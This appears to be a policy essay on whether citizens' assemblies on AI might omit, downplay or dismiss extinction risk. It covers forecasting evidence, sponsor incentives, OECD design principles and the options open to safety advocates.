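The headline of the September 2025 article *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* ended with "They were all wrong."

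Advocates can reasonably say that people who were so surprised by AI's progress should not be the authority on where it leads, but the forecasting results don't show that the higher extinction estimate was right. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the specialists were less accurate on some climate technologies. Participants who predicted the near future well also did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the others.

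The disagreement about extinction was also mainly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, rather than how soon it would arrive. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose only to 1 per cent. Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive without killing everyone has no reason to change their mind if it arrives sooner, unless they think this leaves too little time to make it safe. The few participants the institute asked again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, mostly kept their forecasts.

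An assembly's dismissal of extinction risk could go out of date and still be cited. Members might write that extinction is science fiction because machines cannot do original mathematics, and events might prove them wrong within a year, but the headline would still circulate. Old forecasts are already used this way. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* says clearly that the forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022. Yet *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which includes forecasting data from March 2026, still uses 0.38 per cent for a scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes" and labelled "Superforecasters".

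### What governments and the public do with a verdict

Governments tend to act on the recommendations that suit them. Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, followed 571 proposals from local participation exercises in Spain. Authorities were more likely to carry out a proposal if it cost little, did not challenge existing policy and had support inside the local administration.

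In a country without rules for frontier AI, a recommendation to spend nothing on extinction risk would leave policy unchanged, while a recommendation to create a testing agency or pause development would cost money and disrupt existing plans. If national governments behave like Spanish councils, a dismissal would be more likely to become policy than an endorsement of the safety agenda from an equally good assembly. The comparison is loose because the councils dealt with local matters.

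There is less evidence on how the wider public would react. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) ran a survey experiment with more than 3,000 people in Belgium on minipublics, the academic term for assemblies and similar bodies. Compared with when politicians decided alone, people were more supportive of their political system when a government adopted a minipublic's recommendations and less supportive when it ignored them. A minister who accepted an assembly's dismissal of extinction risk might therefore gain a little public support, and one who introduced compulsory testing despite it might lose some.

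The experiment measured what people thought of politics, so it doesn't show whether they would adopt the assembly's opinion on AI. A large effect on public opinion seems unlikely, because American attitudes to AI barely changed after the Hugging Face breach, which got much more attention than an assembly's report would. A dismissal of extinction risk is more likely to reach ministers, officials and journalists, who read such reports and decide whether to mention them.

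### Strong public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories range from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The prohibition would stay in place until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*).

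An assembly could not end the prohibition alone, because both conditions have to be met. But the statement does not define buy-in, and an assembly of informed citizens is an obvious way to measure it, arguably a better one than a poll. A company that obtained a favourable verdict could claim to have met the buy-in condition and argue only about the science.

A verdict dismissing extinction risk would be weaker evidence of public buy-in for superintelligence than it looks. Members might find extinction far-fetched and still not want superintelligence, because they expect it to take their jobs or put too much power in a few hands. Others might take the danger seriously and still consent. An assembly that only considered whether superintelligence could kill everyone would not have settled whether people want it.

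Campaigners would probably interpret buy-in generously too. The institute's poll found that 5 per cent of Americans supported the current, unregulated development of AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. But the 95 per cent includes people with no firm view and people who want development under stricter rules, which could still be a race.

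The condition also makes it difficult for the signatories to reject an assembly's consent merely because they dislike it, since they have said in advance that public consent matters. They could still object that the assembly's members had not heard the evidence, or that one country's assembly cannot consent for everyone else.

### What a dismissal would show

An assembly can dismiss extinction risk because it thinks extinction is unlikely, because it judges the risk acceptable, or both. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats likelihood and acceptability separately. It starts from rough guesses at the probability of extinction, then calculates how high a probability a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth.

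Suppose two assembly members both vote for the statement "The government should not act on extinction risk." One thinks there is a 3 per cent chance of extinction and accepts it because she expects AI to cure diseases. The other would never accept a 3 per cent chance, but thinks the real chance is one in a million. Advocates can try to change the first member's mind, but she is entitled to make that choice about her own society. The second member's vote rests on a forecast, which could be wrong even if the convenor ran the assembly fairly. If the assembly published only the statement, readers could not tell how many members had voted for each reason.

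It would also help to know what the forecast is based on. Scott Alexander breaks extinction from AI into steps: people build human-level AI, it turns out to want everyone dead, and it kills them. A member who rejects the first step is making a claim about technology that can be checked as the technology develops. A member who accepts the first two but thinks some people would survive is worried about a disaster that most safety advocates also want to prevent, and should not count as dismissive.

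Experts can't simply overrule assembly members on the probability of extinction, because no group has shown that it can estimate this risk. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how hard that would be to show by comparing a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that she never gives any event less than a 1 per cent chance. By one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with confidence. The second forecaster could overestimate every very rare disaster and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that forecasters' hunches about extinction are no more credible than anyone else's. If so, an assembly's view that the risk is negligible is as credible as a specialist's view that it is 10 per cent.

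They also argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a dismissal would strengthen this argument. Opponents of regulation could cite the assembly as proof that reasonable people do reject the belief in extinction risk, without having to show that its members were right. Advocates could answer that the same principle protects people who don't want companies to expose them to a risk because of equally controversial reassurance. That answer is persuasive only if the danger is plausible, which the assembly would have denied.

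Some people think advocates should revise their view if informed citizens reject it. Scott Alexander did something like this after the tournament, lowering his estimate of extinction risk from 33 per cent to between 20 and 25, which cut the odds by between a third and a half. He was responding to people chosen for their accuracy or expertise. An assembly of laypeople would justify a smaller change, and a smaller one still if nobody had put the case to them properly.

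Such a verdict would justify a much larger change in what advocates claim about the public. If a campaigner says that ordinary people would support the safety agenda once they understood the evidence, a dismissal by a well-run assembly would be strong evidence against that prediction. Campaigners may be prone to overestimating how much others agree with them. Karger and colleagues found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be.

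### How much a sponsor stands to lose

A sponsor cares about how a verdict changes what other people think the informed public wants. That effect depends on who runs the assembly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a minister's adviser thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that informed citizens back the safety agenda. A campaign group sponsors an assembly, and the adviser suspects the group of tilting the programme. He thinks the assembly has a 90 per cent chance of endorsing the agenda if informed citizens back it, and a 60 per cent chance if they don't.

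In 100 such assemblies, informed citizens would back the agenda in 50, producing 45 endorsements and 5 refusals. In the other 50 they would not, producing 30 endorsements and 20 refusals. Since 45 of the 75 endorsements come from citizens who back the agenda, an endorsement should raise the adviser's belief that informed citizens back it to 60 per cent. Only 5 of the 25 refusals come from such citizens, so a refusal should lower that belief to 20 per cent. With a neutral convenor, the adviser expects endorsement with probability 0.8 if citizens back the agenda and 0.2 if they don't, so an endorsement should raise the belief to 80 per cent and a refusal should lower it to 20 per cent.

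| | Campaign sponsor | Neutral convenor |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's belief before the verdict | 50% | 50% |
| After an endorsement | 60% | 80% |
| After a refusal | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of endorsement needed to break even | 75% | 50% |

If the sponsor's gain or loss is proportional to the change in the adviser's belief, then with its own assembly it gains 10 points from an endorsement and loses 30 from a refusal. It breaks even when an endorsement is three times as likely as a refusal, which is a 75 per cent chance. With the neutral convenor it gains or loses 30 points, so it breaks even at 50 per cent.

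The higher threshold doesn't in itself make the sponsored assembly a worse bet, because that assembly is also more likely to endorse. A sponsor who shares the adviser's 50 per cent belief expects endorsement exactly 75 per cent of the time, and expects no net gain or loss under either arrangement. A neutral convenor raises the stakes. A sponsor certain that informed citizens agree with it can expect to gain an average of 6 points from its own assembly and 18 from the neutral one. If they in fact disagree, it should expect to lose 6 or 18. A campaign that trusts its case therefore has the most to gain from giving up control, while one that only wants to limit the damage does better with a friendly assembly, even though hardly anyone believes it.

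The example assumes that the adviser knows how much each assembly favours the sponsor and reasons correctly from that. In practice he might not notice a biased programme, and a sponsored endorsement would then help the campaign more than it should. He might also expect a campaign's own assembly to endorse it with probability 0.95, rather than 0.9, if citizens really supported it. A refusal would then lower his belief in that support to about 11 per cent.

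The example also counts every refusal of the sponsor's main demand as equally harmful, even when the report makes other useful recommendations. A vote for compulsory testing over a pause would do less harm than the example suggests. A verdict that dismissed extinction risk could do more harm, because it might lower the adviser's estimate of the danger as well as his estimate of public support.

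## Can the risk be reduced without fixing the result, and does staying away avoid it?

Good design can make an assembly much less likely to leave out frontier risk, and can make a rejection harder to misquote, but it can't stop members from hearing the case and turning it down. Safety advocates who stay away get less protection than it seems, because governments, universities and campaigners are planning assemblies on AI with or without them.

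### A standard to judge by

The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* is the nearest thing to a common standard. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, studied close to 300 deliberative processes, drew up 11 principles and consulted the public on them in early 2020. Under these principles, the question should be neutral and in plain language, and a team at arm's length from the sponsor should run the process and have the final say on it. The sponsor should disclose who paid. Members should meet for at least four full days unless there is a good reason for fewer, and nobody should lobby them.

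The OECD wrote its principles for public authorities, and a campaign group cannot meet the one saying that the commissioning authority should promise to respond to the recommendations or act on them. Campaigners also find it hard to keep their distance from an assembly they organise. *Arcefelismerő AI a bűnüldözésben* (Janovitz, 2026) describes an assembly that the Hungarian civil liberties group TASZ organised. Participants learned about new technologies and their possible dangers, then spent the second half of the day agreeing recommendations for European decision-makers. TASZ was open about its aims, but an official who likes facial recognition could reply that its critics had picked the programme and allowed only one day for it. A group worried about extinction would face the same objection.

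An assembly can follow all the principles and still lean towards its sponsor, so it also helps to ask whether the sponsor would make the same design choice if it expected members to disagree with it.

### Who runs it, and what it asks

An independent convenor gives the members' verdict more weight whichever way it goes, as the earlier comparison of a campaign's own assembly with a neutral one showed. Members can still ignore frontier risk or vote against a pause, and the sponsor has to give up control over the programme. The convenor is not independent if the sponsor can veto speakers or bury the report, so the contract should oblige the convenor to publish whatever members decide. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, similarly argue that evaluators who are hired by AI companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival.

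The OECD recommends an advisory board with different viewpoints only "depending on the context". The case for one is strong here because a board is the best defence against accidental omissions, provided that the convenor asks it what is missing from the programme as well as whether the programme is fair. The drawback is that people will haggle over seats, since experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from almost zero to almost certain and there is no formula for how many seats each opinion deserves. A board of six might have two people who find catastrophe plausible, two who don't, and two who work on jobs or discrimination. A sponsor could still rig the board by choosing weak critics, but letting each camp nominate its own members would prevent this.

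Naming frontier risk in the remit, among other subjects, also makes it less likely that the assembly will leave it out. For example, a convenor could ask, "What, if anything, should the government do about the risks of AI, including risks to jobs, privacy and fair treatment, and the risk that people become unable to control or stop very capable systems?" This question spells out what loss of control means because earlier panels used similar phrases for other things. It also lets members answer "nothing". The question "How should the government stop AI from causing human extinction?" assumes that the danger is real, and would fail the OECD's neutrality test.

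Naming frontier risk as a subject for an assembly has a drawback that advocates may overlook. If members discuss it for a morning and then rank it last, opponents can quote that result, which they could not do if the subject had never come up. Advocates would be trading a likely but mild disappointment for a smaller chance of a worse one. Those who believe that informed citizens would take the risk seriously should accept that trade.

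A remit can also fix the goal and leave members to decide only how to reach it. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* praises the French climate convention for turning a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while weighing who should bear the burden. Members of a similar assembly on AI would consider how to keep powerful systems under human control without imposing unfair burdens, and would have little opportunity to dismiss the danger. This is legitimate if a government has already adopted the goal, but it is manipulation if campaigners set the goal themselves and then announce that the public has endorsed it.

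### Whom members hear, and who the members are

Hearing speakers from several camps makes an assembly less likely to omit catastrophic risk or to dismiss it without having heard the case. At least two speakers should argue for the same measure, since assemblies tend to recommend what several experts repeat. But this takes time. The Swiss assembly had four days, the OECD's minimum. An assembly planned for Central Oregon in December 2026 has only two and a half, according to Cascade Business News' *Central Oregon Civic Action Project Accepting Applications for AI-Focused Civic Assembly*. Organizers can also easily fake balance by matching a gifted speaker on one side with a dull one on the other. Letting each camp choose its own speakers helps prevent this.

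The OECD wants members to be able to question experts and advocates of their own choosing, which protects them if the organisers have left someone out. The February 2025 warning predicted that some governments, including France's, would resist inviting speakers who worry about AI safety, but would not refuse one whom members had asked for. Because people ask for speakers they have heard of, the warning urged scientists to appear on television or popular video channels. It would be fairer for the convenor to give members a list of willing speakers from every camp, with a paragraph on each, after the first weekend. Organisers would then need a gap between weekends to book the speakers.

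The same writer suggested that well-read supporters might consider applying to be members where places depend on volunteering, but warned against flooding assemblies with applications. Even a modest version of this is a bad idea, because members are supposed to resemble the public, and an opponent who discovered that several came from one movement could discredit the whole result.

Some lotteries are more exposed to this than others. The Swiss organisers wrote to random addresses, so a campaigner without a letter could not apply. The Central Oregon organisers opened registration to residents for three weeks and planned to draw 30 names from those who registered. If 20 of 200 registrants were campaigners acting together, a simple lottery would give them about three seats. The OECD allows organisers to match members to the population on attitudes as well as demographics. Matching on concern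 about AI would limit the damage from campaigners of any kind and answer critics who suspected that only worried people had volunteered.

### How members vote, and what the report shows

Voting on each risk separately addresses the problem of one risk displacing another. In the earlier invented example, loss of control came last although 25 of the 40 members feared it. If the members had instead voted yes or no on each issue, and everyone who called an issue a serious worry had voted for action on it, then privacy, deepfakes, jobs, loss of control and schools would have won majorities. Health care, which survived the first method, would have fallen two votes short of a majority. If the rule had required 80 per cent support, only privacy would have passed.

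The drawback of voting on each risk separately is a long list of recommendations. In Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, 40 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A county can work through 35 recommendations about its own offices, but a national government would probably pick the ones it liked. A convenor can hold two votes, first on whether each risk needs action and then on which comes first. It would be manipulation to give frontier risk three lines on the ballot, for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and all forms of discrimination only one.

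Separate votes also help with rejection and dismissal if members vote first on whether the danger is credible, then on whether the risk is acceptable, and last on which remedy they prefer. A vote against a pause then can't be mistaken for a finding that there is nothing to fear. Members may find three ballots tedious. Some will also think the danger too uncertain for a yes or no, so the first ballot needs an "uncertain" option.

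The OECD wants organisers to publish agendas, evidence, recordings and the members' report, and to give members the final say on its wording. It does not ask for vote counts or minority reports, and its emphasis on common ground slightly discourages them, but both are worth having in an assembly on AI risk. Ireland's 39 to 38 vote on cannabis was far less useful to opponents of legalisation than a report saying only that legalisation was rejected would have been. A minority report gives the losing side its own text to quote. But publishing counts also exposes a narrow win, and the prospect of a minority report may make people less willing to compromise. Organisers should therefore set the rule in advance, for example that any five members may add a page. A sponsor that offers the page only after seeing the result, or helps to write it, is trying to overturn the vote.

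### What happens to the result

Pull the Plug demands binding decisions, which would make omission and displacement matter more and make a rejection the worst outcome. An advisory verdict against action would do less damage, but a government could also ignore an advisory one more easily. A government can take a middle course by promising to answer every recommendation by a set date and explain each refusal, which meets the OECD's standard. It has to promise this before the vote, because a minister who decides afterwards whether the assembly was binding or advisory is judging it by its answer.

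Repeating an assembly reduces the harm from any single verdict. Chwalisz's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* sets out eight models for making such bodies a regular part of government. But a permanent assembly may never discuss frontier risk, since whoever sets the agenda can leave it out every year. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) gives an example of a standing climate assembly that takes up the environmental effects of AI, a reasonable topic that wouldn't lead its members to consider loss of control. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes separate parallel juries on safety, the economy, rights and global commons, with a further jury to resolve conflicts between them. Jobs couldn't crowd out safety in the safety jury, but they might in the jury that resolves conflicts.

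A sponsor that repeats an assembly can end up asking again until it gets the answer it wants, or be suspected of doing so. It can avoid the suspicion by setting the date of the next assembly, or the events that would trigger it, before anyone knows the first result.

### Does an early verdict stick?

The February 2025 warning describes an imaginary world climate assembly in the early 1970s, whose members might have decided that air pollution was important and climate change a problem for the long term. The writer argued that if politicians had kept that conclusion in mind, they would have responded more weakly once the danger was clear. The writer thought a similar outcome for AI was not very plausible, but plausible enough to act on, and suspected that a global deliberation on AI might happen only once.

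The members of that imaginary assembly would not have been foolish, given what scientists could tell them at the time. The harm would have come from people who cited the verdict after the evidence had changed.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) takes the opposite view of early results. She wants to start with a quick worldwide consultation through the AI models that people already use, which could produce a draft within months. Participants would then deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, and a final global assembly could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier results. She wants to start fast because there may not be time for the slow version. If there is time, the slower stages should take over before the first draft becomes hard to change.

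The two views differ on whether anyone will pay for the later stages. If money or political interest ran out after the first stage, the surviving document would be one that AI companies' models had compiled. Landemore admits that these models are not neutral and that the companies have a stake in the outcome. She still thinks an imperfect document is better than nothing, while the 1970s pessimist expects people to keep treating it as the verdict.

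The evidence from past cases is mixed on whether results keep their influence. People still mentioned the 2016 South Australian jury in 2025, but mainly as an example of a process that went wrong. In South Korea, a change of president did more to end the nuclear phase-out than the 2017 vote, and by 2026 the ministry was relying on new polls. The 2022 forecasting tournament's figure of 0.38 per cent has lasted best, because it is short and easy to copy. The French convention's 2020 climate proposals rarely come up in the debate about AI, though Landemore and others cite the convention as proof that assemblies work.

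These are the cases people remember, so they overstate how long a typical result lasts. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide, and few have a lasting reputation outside their own country. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly citations decline, though a researcher could count mentions in parliamentary records year by year. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the risk comes from a single number or a one-sentence finding, since a list of recommendations fades.

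AI also develops faster than climate change. A verdict based on what AI systems could not do would look dated sooner, but advocates would have less time to correct it. Members could put a review date in their report and say what evidence would change their minds. Someone has to arrange that review, and DemocracyNext's *From Projects to Permanence* advises organisers to invest early in what comes after a first assembly.

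Waiting for a more worried public is a poor alternative. American opinion barely moved after the Hugging Face breach, and the decisions that an assembly might influence would be made in the meantime.

### Assemblies that are coming anyway

The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI has the largest plans, but by late 2026 it did not appear to have published results beyond the pilot with students. According to Missions Publiques, the coalition has support from the French, Swiss and British governments and more than 80 civil society and business organisations, and its first cycle is to combine decentralised assemblies with deliberative polling and involve more than 10,000 people. In early 2025 its supporters expected the cycle to start that June. Its founders have worked on this scale before, on the Missions Publiques project "We, the Internet", in which more than 5,500 people in 77 countries took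 part, according to Democracy Without Borders.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign, not yet an assembly. It is modelled on a citizens' track on climate that began at the COP30 climate summit in 2025, and Switzerland's foreign ministry was a partner in its first online workshop, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). The campaign published a white paper on 6 July 2026, when the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva with 163 countries attending. In it, the campaign asks leaders to create "docking points", places in the UN process where officials would have to hear the results of public deliberations.

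The UN has not visibly agreed to this. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes of the Geneva meeting as unequal access to AI, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations, and Switzerland will host an AI summit the same year. The Global Network Initiative reported that a Swiss official told a meeting that preparations would connect existing communities instead of creating new ones. That could favour the Citizens' Track, which already has a network, but it does not guarantee an assembly.

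Much of the track's immediate work concerns less formal events. In *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*, Davies (2026) distinguishes formal citizens' assemblies from community assemblies and from shorter conversations, which last one and a half to three hours, are open to anyone who turns up, and use simple slides, cards or videos. CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, says in *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the campaign planned to write a toolkit for community assemblies with its partners in October 2026. Groups that use the toolkit will organise their own events.

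For safety advocates, that toolkit may matter more than any one assembly, because a subject missing from its cards could be missing from hundreds of assemblies. The results will be weak evidence of what the public thinks, since participants choose to come. Officials may still cite them as the voice of citizens, and headlines can easily omit the difference between a community assembly and a citizens' assembly.

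The UK government does not appear to have replied to the proposal for a standing assembly on AI that the Edinburgh Futures Institute publicised. Because the proposal came from stakeholders, it has less authority than a recommendation from citizens chosen by lot. But it would be the easiest of the three for a single government to adopt, and a standing assembly would deal with the 1970s problem better than a one-off event.

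Smaller assemblies are going ahead without any of this. Snohomish County has finished its own. The Central Oregon assembly will advise on how to involve the public in local and state decisions about AI. Earlier, an online poll and conversations with more than 400 residents found concerns about data centres, jobs, education and surveillance. Neither remit gives members much reason to discuss extinction, so both are likely to join the assemblies that left it out.

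### Four courses for advocates

| Course | Influence over the assembly | Position after an unwelcome verdict | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor one | Gets the question asked; little beyond that if the convenor is independent | Hardest to disown | Recruitment, venues, members' pay and months of work |
| Give evidence | Some of what members hear | Cannot say that members never heard the case | Preparation by a few good speakers |
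| Back assemblies in general | Some say in shared materials and standards | Looks inconsistent if it rejects the result | Staff time, and public commitment to a process it doesn't control |
| Stay out | None | Free to criticise, usually too late | Omission becomes more likely |

Giving evidence is the best course for most campaign groups. It directly addresses omission, the outcome of every AI assembly with a broad remit so far, and it respects members' freedom to disagree. It costs little, and organisers are sometimes open to offers of help with the programme, according to the February 2025 warning. The risk is that if members hear a capable speaker on loss of control and still think the idea far-fetched, advocates can no longer blame the agenda.

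A charitable foundation is a better sponsor than a group that campaigns for a pause, because it can more credibly say that it wants to know the answer. It can pay an independent convenor to recruit several groups and have only some of them hear about frontier risk, which would give evidence of how that information affects their verdicts. PauseAI could fund the same study under the same rules, but a favourable result would persuade fewer people and an unfavourable one would hurt its case more.

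PauseAI UK backed assemblies in general when it marched with Pull the Plug. Doing so brings a campaign allies and a representative present when groups write toolkits and remits. It also commits the campaign to the principle that citizens should decide. That commitment is honest only if the campaign would accept a vote against it, at least as a fair statement of what the assembly's members wanted. Its leaders should agree on whether they would accept such a vote before they sign a joint demand.

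There is a serious case for staying out. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to randomly chosen panels and should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A campaigner could conclude that a year spent building a membership does more good than a year spent preparing for one assembly, because members can still put pressure on politicians after the assembly ends. Polls are also quicker and cheaper, though Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, observes that they give only broad indications of how the public would judge different proposals.

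Officials can cite an assembly that no safety advocate attended just as easily as one where several spoke. Staying away does let a campaign criticise the assembly afterwards without having taken part in it, but critics who speak up only after losing tend to look like bad losers, as some critics of the forecasting tournament did.

An advocate can refuse one badly designed assembly without refusing them all. Good grounds for declining include a sponsor who controls the speakers, a remit that assumes its own answer, or a sponsor who won't promise to publish the result. Those reasons are credible only if the advocate publishes them before the members meet, and would also decline an assembly that looked likely to vote for a pause for the same reasons.
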